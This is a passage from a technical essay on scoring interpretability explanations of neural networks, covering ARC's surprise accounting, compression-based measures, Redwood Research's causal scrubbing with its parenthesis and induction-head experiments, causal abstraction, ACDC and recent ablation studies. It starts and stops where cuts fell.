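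In 2024 Hilton said that ARC was preparing a paper on these issues but the core issue remained unresolved. As of June 2026, none of Hilton's posts on ARC's website presents a paper on reference classes. Hilton may have meant the October 2024 paper on iterated estimation, although ARC dates most of that work to 2023. That paper tests estimators against a known distribution of problems, so it does not settle how to choose the distribution.

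### Three candidate prices

ARC's first price was simply length. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues suggested measuring the quality of an explanation π of a behaviour φ as

log(estimated probability of φ given π) − |π|

where |π| is the length of π. They used this to say what is wrong with checking every input: each step of the check seems to work out by coincidence, so the check is as surprising as the behaviour itself. They considered length too crude a price, because it treats every step as surprising when only some steps involve coincidences.

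There are now at least three candidates for the price:

- **Description length** is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, compared with an empty one.
- **Information gain** is the average of log₂(p/q), where q is the default probability of what happens in the network and p is its probability under the explanation.
- **Computational cost** is the number of operations it takes to run the estimator with the explanation.

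Description length and information gain are equal for Hilton's circuit. By default, the four combinations of AND and OR in a pair of gates each have probability 0.25. Knowing that the two gates are opposite raises the probability of two combinations to 0.5 and rules out the others, so the information gain is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Writing "opposite" rather than "same" also takes 1 bit. For the 7 pairs, both measures total 7 bits.

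The two totals agree because describing the pattern takes as many bits as it saves. Listing the 14 gates in the two halves takes 14 bits. Using the pattern takes 7 bits for the pairs and 7 for the gates in the top half, also 14 in total.

With a more efficient code, the length of the explanation no longer matches the information gain. In a language suited to circuits, the statement "every pair is opposite" might take only a few bits, whether there are 7 pairs or 1,000. The information gain for 1,000 pairs is still 1,000 bits, because random gates fit the pattern only once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries. Hilton's stopping test requires the larger figure, because the bits of optimization for such a circuit would also be around 1,000, and a total of a few bits would fall far short of that.

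### Pricing a list of correlations

Description length and information gain also differ for sparse covariance propagation, where the explanation is a list of pairs of quantities to track. The simplest description length is 1 bit for each pair on the list. The information gain from a pair depends on how closely its two quantities are related. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the default treats them as independent, the gain is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

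| What the explanation points out | Description length | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two gates are opposite | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two activations have correlation 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| Two activations have correlation 0.71 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Two activations have correlation 0.99 | 1 bit | 2.8 bits |
| One activation exactly determines the other | 1 bit | Infinite |

The third and the last of these correlations both occur in the small graph with a = z₁ + z₂ and b = 1 + z₂. The correlation between a and b is 0.71, so pointing it out adds half a bit of surprise. But z₂ exactly determines b, and an exact relation between continuous quantities has infinite information gain. Rounding both quantities makes the gain finite, but it then depends on the rounding, at about 5.4 bits to the nearest 0.1 and 8.7 bits to the nearest 0.01. Neither figure seems right, because the relation is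 just the graph's definition of b. It should add no surprise under ARC's rule that consequences of known facts add none.

The distribution we average over also matters. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9 and an explanation wrongly gives it as −0.9. If we average log₂(p/q) over the network's actual activations, we get about −11 bits, so the wrong claim lowers the explanation's total. If we average over the distribution that the explanation describes, we get 1.2 bits, the same as for the correct claim. The second average is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

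### Information hidden in the estimator

All three bit counts depend on where the explanation ends and the estimator begins. Suppose an estimator for Hilton's circuit can only be told whether to guess at random or run the circuit on all 256 inputs. The explanation "use the empirical answer" takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise in the outputs. Its total of 1 bit is far below 23, but only because the estimator now contains all the information about the circuit.

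Less obvious versions of this are hard to avoid. The small graph has five nodes and therefore ten pairs, so an explanation that specifies whether to track each pair takes 10 bits. If the estimator instead has a single switch for tracking every pair, the same explanation takes 1 bit. If the estimator tracked the one important pair by default, an empty explanation would be enough. Even Hilton's 15 bits leave out the knowledge of the wiring and the arithmetic needed to work out, from the pattern of NOTs, how the correlation weakens from layer to layer.

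Information gain exposes the one-bit trick if the default distribution covers the circuit itself. Running the circuit uses all 45 of its two-way choices, so the total is 45 bits. But estimators for neural networks usually take the weights as given, and their default distributions cover only activations. Gates correspond to weights, and the values on wires correspond to activations, so Hilton counted bits for facts that most methods for real networks take as given. The two kinds of total are therefore not comparable.

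Counting computation can also expose the trick, because operations count whether they belong to the estimator or to the explanation. Running 15 gates on 256 inputs takes 3,840 operations, but someone has to choose how to convert operations to bits before adding them to the remaining surprise. At 1 bit per operation, the trick takes more than 3,800 bits and fails. If we count only the logarithm of the number of operations, it takes 12 bits plus 1 for the instruction, and still beats Hilton's 23.

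Counting computation also doesn't penalize an estimator for storing the answer. Someone who has already seen the circuit could write an estimator that always returns TRUE, which takes almost no computation. To prevent this, we would have to choose the estimator before the circuit, or also count the length of the estimator's program.

ARC now treats the estimator's computation and the explanation's length separately. It gives the estimator a computing budget and hopes that a single explanation about as large as the network will be enough for typical questions about that network. A random network should need no explanation. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice, because the choice of question can hide information.

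### Choosing a model and explaining one

Readers of Hilton's post also asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, which picks the statistical model M that minimizes

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D with the model's help. The Bayesian information criterion, halved and expressed in bits, charges ½ log₂ n for each adjustable parameter, where n is the number of data points, and adds the surprise of the data under the fitted model.

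Hilton answered that the basic idea is the same but the problem is different. For the circuit, the data would presumably be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. Under minimum description length, the best model would then be a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a single parameter for the share of TRUE outputs would do just as well, with a penalty of ½ log₂ 256 = 4 bits and no remaining surprise. Both are good models of the data, but neither explains why Hilton's 15 gates produce those outputs. In surprise accounting, the circuit is fixed, and an explanation has to derive the outputs from facts about it.

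Minimum description length doesn't settle the choice of reference class either, because the length of a description depends on the language. One proposal is to use the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which is negligible for a large dataset but can outweigh a difference of ten or twenty bits between explanations. Also, no general procedure can find the shortest program.

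### Scores based on compression

Some recent work applies minimum description length to the explanation of a given network, which brings it closer to ARC's score. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats the network's behaviour as the data and a human-readable explanation as the hypothesis. Its two terms are the complexity of the explanation and the number of bits needed to correct the explanation to match the network.

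They set a required level of accuracy and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it, rather than minimizing the sum, because the network is known exactly and there is no noise to allow for. They also require the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that component does, within some tolerance. "The circuit always outputs TRUE" would fail because nobody could reconstruct the gates from it.

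Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the person interpreting the network. They therefore bound it by the sum of two terms. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the components and their connections, which a program can measure. The second is the number of bits needed to relate the components to human concepts, which varies from person to person. A decomposition with simpler components is an improvement only if it reduces the first term by at least as much as it increases the second.

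Even the measurable bit count requires a probability distribution, because it is −log₂ of the probability assigned to a description. Gauderis and colleagues propose a distribution that favours structures people tend to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. This distribution serves as a reference class, but it can give the opposite result to Hilton's, because regular structure takes few bits under a distribution that favours it, whereas every regularity adds bits under Hilton's random gates. Gauderis and colleagues also note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human reader.

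A short description is not always an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. They want the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. ARC doesn't require that a person can follow an explanation, so it can't reject a zip archive of the weights for being unreadable. Information gain rules the archive out because it fixes every weight, and the number of bits counted for that depends on how improbable those weights were, however small the file is.

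Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits given some background theory, and its Kolmogorov complexity. It also defines an explanation E as "hard to vary" if no small edit increases

log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E.

This has the same form as ARC's formula from 2022, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it differently. They compare an explanation only with slightly altered versions of itself, so an explanation could pass this test even if a completely different one had a much better score.

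The choice between these measures has practical effects. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers usually judge simplicity by how many features are active at once. That count doesn't reflect the size of the dictionary, even though identifying one feature takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of a thousand and about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, measuring description length instead of counting features gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and stopped features from splitting into needlessly fine ones. They still regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question.

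How to measure an explanation's length in bits was still an open question in October 2026. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that divides a language model's weights into simple components and tries to use as few of them as possible on each input. Researchers want a short description of the computation the weights carry out, and the paper acknowledges that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for this. It gives no reason to think its proxies are the best ones.

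### Measuring the surprise that remains

The other half of the score, the surprise given the explanation, is well defined when the explanation assigns a probability to every output, but many estimators return only a single number. For example, Wu's estimate for the max-of-k network was 0.99992, and the true soft accuracy was 0.99990. To convert this error into bits, we need a probability that the estimate doesn't provide.

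One option is to read the estimate as the probability of a correct answer on each input. The error then adds about 0.000003 bits per input, which is negligible over 1,000 inputs but comes to more than a trillion bits over all 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. Another option is to attach a typical error to the estimate and assume that errors follow a bell curve. Being off by 0.00002 then adds only 0.03 bits if the typical error is 0.0001, but 11.5 bits if it is 0.000005. The estimator itself would have to provide the typical error, and Wu's does not.

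Continuous outputs cause a further problem because they have probability densities rather than probabilities. A density can be greater than 1, which makes the surprise negative. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a density of about 40 at its peak, so an output there has a surprise of −5.3 bits. Surprise also depends on the units, so switching from metres to millimetres would add about 10 bits to every output. The difference between two explanations stays the same as long as both use the same units, so the score can still rank them, but the total has no fixed value to compare with the bits of optimization.

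The total also depends on how many inputs are counted, as it did for the circuit. For a network with infinitely many possible inputs, any explanation that leaves some surprise on a typical input has an infinite total. Hilton suggests using a sample to establish a single claim about the network, then looking for the best explanation of that claim. For the circuit, the claim might be that at least 99% of the outputs are TRUE. This claim has about 241 bits of surprise with no explanation. Explaining it by the final OR gate reduces the total to about 95 bits, and explaining it by the full pattern reduces the total to 23. The full pattern is still the best explanation, and it also shows that the remaining 1% of outputs are TRUE.

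This method requires someone to choose the claim, and a weaker claim can favour a shallower explanation. If the claim were only that at least 75% of the outputs are TRUE, the final OR gate would explain it with a total surprise of about 2 bits, and there would be no reason to look for the rest of the pattern.

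## Causal scrubbing, a test that swaps activations

To score an explanation of a trained network, we need to know how much of the network's behaviour it accounts for. Hilton could work this out on paper for a circuit of 15 gates, but real networks are far too large for that. Causal scrubbing instead runs the network while swapping activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter, and measures how much of the performance remains.

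Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*. ARC's work on heuristic explanations strongly influenced Redwood's approach and, like ARC, Redwood treats its conclusions as open to revision. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives a fuller account with proofs and more detailed results.

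### The three parts of a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing describes a behaviour as an average over a dataset D:

E[f(x)], with x drawn from D

Each x contains an input and its correct label, and f runs the network and returns its loss on that label. The dataset D determines which behaviour needs explaining. For example, to study how a language model continues repeated phrases, researchers can restrict D to texts in which a phrase has begun to repeat.

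A hypothesis has three parts, written (G, I, c):

- **G** is a computational graph of f. Researchers may redraw it in any way that leaves f(x) the same for every x in the dataset.
- **I** is the interpretation, a graph whose nodes compute features that people can understand, such as whether a number exceeds 3.
- **c** is the correspondence, which matches each node of I with a different node of G. Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have an arrow between their counterparts.

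The nodes of G that have a counterpart in I are the important ones. According to the hypothesis, the other nodes carry no information that matters for the behaviour.

Redrawing G lets researchers test detailed claims. For example, they can split an activation into a predicted value and the prediction error, then claim that only the predicted value matters. They can also split a sum into its terms, or combine many small calculations into one node. Chan and colleagues found this freedom very useful in practice, but also call it one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

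The correspondence doesn't specify which activation stands for which value. If a node represents whether a number exceeds 3, its activation might be high for "yes" and low for "no", or the reverse. The test only checks that inputs with the same answer are interchangeable at that node.

### Swapping activations from the output back to the input

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that reads three numbers and outputs TRUE if either of the first two exceeds 3. Nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and node D combines their results. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D outputs TRUE if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter.

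The first number exceeds 3 in both of the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the hypothesis permits replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other. It also permits swapping D, because both inputs have the label TRUE. But it doesn't permit swapping B on its own, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input.

The algorithm makes as many permitted swaps as it can in a single run. It starts at the output and works back towards the input:

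1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The network's final output will be compared with this input's label, TRUE.
2. For D, draw any input that gives the same answer to "does either of the first two numbers exceed 3?" Suppose this is (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number exceeds 3, such as (7, 2, 5). For C, draw any input at all.
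4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input. If that input is (3, 5, 8), A runs on (9, 5, 8). In the same way, keep the 2 for B and replace the numbers around it.
5. Compute A, B and C on these mixed inputs, feed the results into D, and calculate the loss against the label TRUE.

In the original run, A and B both detected a number greater than 3. In the scrubbed run, only A did, but D should still output TRUE. If A also depended on the second number, or D depended on C, some of these swaps would produce wrong answers.

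A and B have to agree with the same input, here (8, 0, 4). Suppose we instead drew their inputs separately and required only that each contain a number greater than 3 in one of the first two places. Both checks could then fail, which would make D output FALSE. If every number is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, this would happen about 8% of the time even though the hypothesis is correct.

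We can picture the procedure on a treeified graph, in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Normally the copies are identical, but causal scrubbing fills them with different inputs, and Chan and colleagues prove that it chooses these as randomly as the hypothesis allows. Averaging the loss over many runs gives the scrubbed expectation, which should be close to E[f(x)] if the hypothesis is right.

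By convention, all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same important node take their values from one random input. Drawing a separate input for each would make the result depend on how finely someone had divided the graph, for example on whether a layer of attention heads counts as one node or eight.

### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value on another input from the dataset. Older tests more often set the activation to zero or to its average. The appropriate replacement depends on what "this part doesn't matter" means.

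Redwood Research takes the claim that an activation doesn't matter to mean that the network may rely on the activation having its usual range of values, but not on which value goes with which input. Resampling the activation from another input keeps the usual range and breaks the link to the current input. If the claim meant that the network never used the activation, we could replace it with an enormous number and nothing would change, but in practice this would wreck almost any network.

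Zero and mean ablation can set activations to values they never normally take. For example, an activation that is always +1 or −1 might average 0, but the network was never trained to handle 0. Suppose the network happens to give higher answers when this activation is 0. Mean ablation will then improve performance on data where the network's answers are usually too low and harm it where they are usually too high. Neither result shows whether the activation carried useful information.

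A fixed value also removes variation, which can hide a part's importance. Chan and colleagues describe a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. The network normally uses parts M1 and M2, but if M2 is off, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Setting M2 to zero therefore makes it look irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the network plausible but wrong information, and performance drops.

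### Loss recovered

The usual score is loss recovered:

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when the labels are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A hypothesis that preserves the original loss scores 100%, and one that raises it to the shuffled loss scores 0%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues warn that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

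We can calculate the fraction of loss recovered for an incomplete hypothesis about the network above. Suppose the numbers are random digits, the network is always right, and the loss is its error rate. In this hypothesis, which leaves out B, D represents only whether the first number exceeds 3. When the first number does exceed 3, as it does for 60% of inputs, the scrubbed network is still right. For the rest, the answer depends on the second number, but scrubbing gives B a random one, so the output is right only 52% of the time. The overall error rate is 19.2%. With shuffled labels it is 26.9%, so the fraction recovered is (26.9 − 19.2)/26.9, or about 29%.

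Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat. The right answer is TRUE for 84% of the inputs, so always answering TRUE would give an error rate of 16%, lower than the scrubbed network's. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline deliberately, because they want to explain why the network gives the outputs it does. If its outputs were unrelated to its inputs, its loss would be the shuffled loss.

As with other ablation tests, a hypothesis can get a perfect score while explaining nothing. This happens if I has a single node that gives the correct answer and c matches it with the entire network, because swaps are then allowed only between inputs with the same answer. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific hypotheses but let the researcher judge how specific a hypothesis is. Loss recovered therefore has no counterpart to the first part of ARC's score.

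### A network that checks parentheses

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one after it. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. It was 99.99% accurate on the random strings used in the tests.

A string is balanced if it passes two checks. It must have as many opening parentheses as closing ones, and as you read it from right to left, the opening ones must never outnumber the closing ones. Earlier work had suggested that the network does something very similar. The researchers number layers and heads from 0, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. Their hypothesis had three parts:

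- **What the heads report.** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 reports whether the string passes the right-to-left check.
- **Where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information.** They read it from the first parenthesis's position, where head 0.0 has already recorded the proportion of opening parentheses in the string.
- **Where head 2.1 gets its information.** It reads from every position whether the right-to-left check failed there.

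| Hypothesis tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| What the heads report | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus the source for 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus the source for 2.1 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three parts | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

More specific claims permit more swaps, so small mistakes in them have more chances to change the network's output. A single run that tests all three parts mixes activations from up to 51 inputs, 42 of them for head 2.1. One failed position is enough for this head to reject a string, so a misleading activation at any position can make the network classify a balanced string as unbalanced.

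The researchers used the scores to improve their hypothesis. At first they assumed that head 0.0 attends only to the current position and later ones. It also gives some attention to earlier positions, and accounting for this raised the score for the claim about head 2.1 from 77% to 84%.

An early version of the hypothesis left out the check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and still recovered 88%. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody could have told from this number alone that a check was missing. Adding it raised the score to 93%. They also gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 a random output from head 0.0, as if the two heads didn't depend on it. That recovered 84%, only 4 points less than the hypothesis that they do.

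The scores also look better with this baseline than they might with another. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving a 26% probability of "balanced" would produce a loss of about 0.57. Under the full hypothesis, the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, more than twice as high. The swaps did preserve some of the network's ability to classify strings, since its accuracy was still better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced", but the scrubbed network was often very confident when it was wrong.

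### Induction heads in a small language model

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a repeated phrase. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Dursley" might appear in a text as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If "urs" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "urs" and predicts "ley".

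According to the simple account of how this works, an earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "ley" also records that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head attends to a position with this record and copies the token there.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer, attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. The test has to separate each head's queries, keys and values. A head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each available position to decide where to attend, then copies a *value* from the positions it attends to. In the simple account, queries and values come directly from the tokens, and keys come from the earlier head that copies the previous token.

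The percentages here have a different baseline from those for the parenthesis checker. The researchers chose tokens after which induction often helps, and the model's loss on those examples was 0.160. When they gave the induction heads unrelated text but left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213. They counted 0.213 as 0% and 0.160 as 100%, so the scores measure only the contribution of the induction heads.

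The simple account recovered 35%. The researchers then revised it four times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average attention of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
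| Assume three of them attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The largest error in the simple account concerned queries. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, which changes the information that the induction heads receive in a predictable way. Allowing for this raised the total to 62%. The induction heads also respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. Letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised the total to 76%.

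The hypothesis that recovers 91% lets four first-layer heads work normally without specifying what they do. Three of these heads attend mainly to copies of the current token elsewhere in the text. All copies start with the same representation, so attending to them has about the same effect as attending to the current token. The final revision is more specific. It treats these three heads as always attending to the current token, scrubs any difference, and recovers 86%.

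In every row, the combined score is within about 2 points of the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the combined score was 0.35. This is roughly what we would expect if each mistake independently removed a share of the heads' benefit. An explanation made of many fairly accurate parts could therefore have a low total score.

It is unclear how much of the rise from 35% to 86% reflects better understanding, because the researchers used the score both to find the revisions and to judge them, and may have partly fitted the hypothesis to the test. Some of the people who had originally studied induction heads guessed roughly the right starting score when the researchers described the experiment to them, so the low score was less of a discovery than it might seem. Redwood Research considers the experiments early demonstrations,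 and some of its researchers later doubted what the percentages meant.

### What the test cannot check

Causal scrubbing only swaps activations between inputs that agree exactly on the claimed feature, which is awkward when the feature is continuous. If a node represents temperature, an input at 20.1 degrees should be a good substitute for one at 20.2, but the algorithm doesn't allow the swap. Redwood Research experimented with a version that makes some swaps more likely than others instead of allowing or forbidding them. That version still had conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

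Some features are so specific that only one input in the dataset has them. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others. Even a large collection of text from the web probably contains only one such text. The algorithm can then only replace the text with itself, so the hypothesis passes without being tested. Generating new texts with the required feature would solve this, but the basic algorithm uses only texts from the dataset.

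The test also can't distinguish features that always occur together in the dataset. Suppose that in all the examples, the first number exceeds 3 exactly when it is odd. The hypothesis that A checks whether the number is odd would permit the same swaps as the hypothesis that A checks whether it exceeds 3, so both would get the same score. If the features agree on most inputs but not all, the wrong hypothesis can still score well, as the parenthesis hypothesis did even though it left out the opening check.

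The amount of computation required is another limit. The algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. For example, an interpretation with ten layers of three nodes, each connected to every node in the next layer, has 30 nodes before the output but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths from the first layer to the output. Redwood's researchers acknowledged the problem and said they had tried several times to fix it.

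### Causal abstraction and circuit discovery

Causal abstraction is a general theory of when a simple model correctly describes the causes at work in a more complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory as a common language for many interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing. The theory's basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which makes the same change to the network and to the simple model that interprets it, then checks whether their outputs still match.

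For example, suppose the network that checks for numbers greater than 3 runs on (1, 2, 7), where the answer is FALSE, and we replace A's activation with its value on (5, 6, 7). In the interpretation, this changes the answer to "does the first number exceed 3?" from no to yes, so the network's output should change to TRUE. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network's output matches the interpretation's.

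Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two inputs disagree about A. It only makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right, while an interchange intervention can also test whether the behaviour changes when it should. If a hypothesis includes a node that the network doesn't use, swapping that node has no effect. Causal scrubbing can't detect this mistake, but an interchange intervention can, because the hypothesis predicts a change that doesn't happen.

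Causal scrubbing tests the entire hypothesis at once. An earlier version of the same work, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), describes it as an intervention on every connection in the network. The test also resamples parts that the interpretation leaves out, so it can detect when the interpretation is missing something important.

Automatic circuit discovery uses a much simpler kind of hypothesis. The best-known algorithm, ACDC, looks for a circuit, the set of connections a network needs for a task. It works back from the output and replaces the activation on each connection with its value on a corrupted version of the input. If this changes the network's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection.

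*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) gives a typical example. In the prompts, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The corrupted prompts swap or replace the names. The researchers measured the change in the model's output as a KL divergence and set the threshold at 0.03. A lower threshold would have kept more connections.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC and describes each of its steps as a test of a causal scrubbing hypothesis. Each hypothesis claims only that a path matters or doesn't, so it is quick to test. In one test on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections and found every type of component that researchers had already identified for the task. But as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, ACDC only locates the components,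 and people still have to work out what they do. Causal scrubbing can also test claims about what each component represents.

### Ablation tests in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check whether a circuit really causes a behaviour. It estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Variance explained is a different measure from loss recovered, but it also shows a substantial part left unexplained.

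Much of the direct use of causal scrubbing has been on very small networks. In a comment on Redwood's post, one researcher reported that published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) held up quite well when tested this way. The replacement step, resampling, has spread further than the full method. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

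Mean ablation is still used, however. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, fixing all activations outside the circuit at their averages. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections does this almost perfectly.

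They also found that removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This is good evidence that they had found the right components, though Redwood's objection to fixed values still applies. They used separate, manual experiments to check what individual nodes represent.

Gao and colleagues also used one explanation to predict a mistake. They had concluded that a model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model produce the wrong closing brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Unlike an ablation score, such a prediction doesn't depend on what replaces the missing activations.

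Other recent work tries to make ablation more reliable. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the common practice of setting one attention head to zero and treating a drop in performance as evidence that the head matters. Using GPT-2 Small, it argues that the drop should be larger than the drop from ablating comparable heads, measured on data that wasn't used to choose the head. The model must also perform well enough beforehand for a drop to be measurable. If it is already failing at the task, removing an important head may appear to do nothing.

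*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind such tests. One is that the identified components include every route by which information reaches the output. Another is that swapping an activation doesn't make the network use a route it normally leaves unused. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses sampling error with statistical guarantees meant to stay valid whenever the experimenter stops collecting data. These guarantees can show how precisely an experiment measured a score, but they can't correct a poor choice of replacement or baseline.

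## Causal scrubbing read as an estimate with a surprise score

Loss recovered measures how much of a network's performance remains after the swaps, but it leaves out the surprise of the hypothesis that permits them. A theorem about causal scrubbing shows that the algorithm samples its inputs as randomly as the hypothesis allows. Entropy measures this randomness in bits, so the amount by which a hypothesis reduces it can serve as the first part of a surprise score, with the scrubbed loss as the second.

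### The maximum-entropy theorem

Many distributions can fit the same facts, and the maximum-entropy distribution is the most random of them. If we know only that a die has six faces, this distribution gives every face the same probability. If we know how each of two quantities varies but not how they are related, it makes them independent.

Redwood Research applies this idea to the copies of the input in the treeified graph. The features that enter each node of the interpretation must still occur together as often as they would if all the copies were the same. For example, node D in the network that checks for numbers greater than 3 combines two checks. With random digits, both checks succeed on 36% of ordinary inputs, only one succeeds on 48%, and neither succeeds on 16%. Scrubbed runs have the same percentages, even though the two checks read different inputs.

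To prove this, we can follow the algorithm back from the output. It draws its first input at random from the dataset, then draws the next from the inputs that share some feature with the first, such as the label TRUE. Since 84% of first draws have the label TRUE, 84% of second draws do too, and within each label every input is equally likely. So the second input is also a random draw from the dataset, as is every later one. Each node takes its incoming features from one such draw, so the features occur in the same combinations as in the dataset.

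The theorem says that causal scrubbing gives the maximum-entropy distribution among all those that preserve these combinations. The proof moves a cut through the tree from the output towards the inputs. At each step, the cut passes one more node and replaces the node's output y with its inputs x. If z stands for all the other values on the cut and H for entropy, then

H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − I(x; z | y)

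The last term is the mutual information between x and z given y, which measures how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other when y is already known. The preserved combinations fix H(x) and H(y), and the previous step made H(y, z) as large as possible. Mutual information is never negative, so the entropy is greatest when this term is zero. Causal scrubbing makes it zero because it uses only y to choose x. For a finite dataset, exactly one distribution reaches the maximum.

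The same steps give a formula for the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. It is the entropy of the interpretation's output, plus the information lost at each node (the entropy of the node's inputs minus the entropy of its output). In the example, nodes A, B and C each read three digits, so nine digits enter the calculation:

- The final answer, which is TRUE for 84% of inputs, has 0.63 bits of entropy.
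- D loses 1.31 bits when it combines the two checks.
- A and B lose 2.35 bits each when they reduce a digit to a yes-or-no answer.
- The other seven digits don't matter under the hypothesis, so all of their 23.25 bits are lost.

The total is 29.9 bits, the same as for nine independent random digits. On their own, the scrubbed digits are completely random, and the hypothesis restricts only how they relate to the label.

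### Independence with named exceptions

Without a hypothesis, the maximum-entropy choice makes every path's input independent of the others and of the label, which is ARC's presumption of independence. A hypothesis specifies exceptions to this presumption. If the hypothesis is that A indicates whether the first number exceeds 3, the input to A must match the rest of the run on that feature but need not match it on anything else.

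Christiano and colleagues follow the mathematician Terence Tao's account of such reasoning. Tao says that when two events have a known correlation and nobody suspects any further correlation, we should treat them as independent given whatever causes the known one. The zero term in the proof expresses the same rule, with y as the cause.

The guess of 0.81 for the missing covariance of X and Z, which corrected the negative estimate for (X − 2Y + Z)², is also the maximum-entropy guess. Christiano and colleagues can compute such guesses quickly when the known covariances form a tree. Causal scrubbing has a similar advantage on a treeified graph, where it can draw the inputs one node at a time. But Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to approximate maximum entropy for relations among many quantities. Some constraints on a continuous variable also have no maximum-entropy distribution,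 a problem that cannot arise with a finite dataset. In these cases, a distribution can get ever closer to the greatest possible entropy by putting ever smaller probabilities on ever larger values, but it never reaches it.

### A price for swaps on paths

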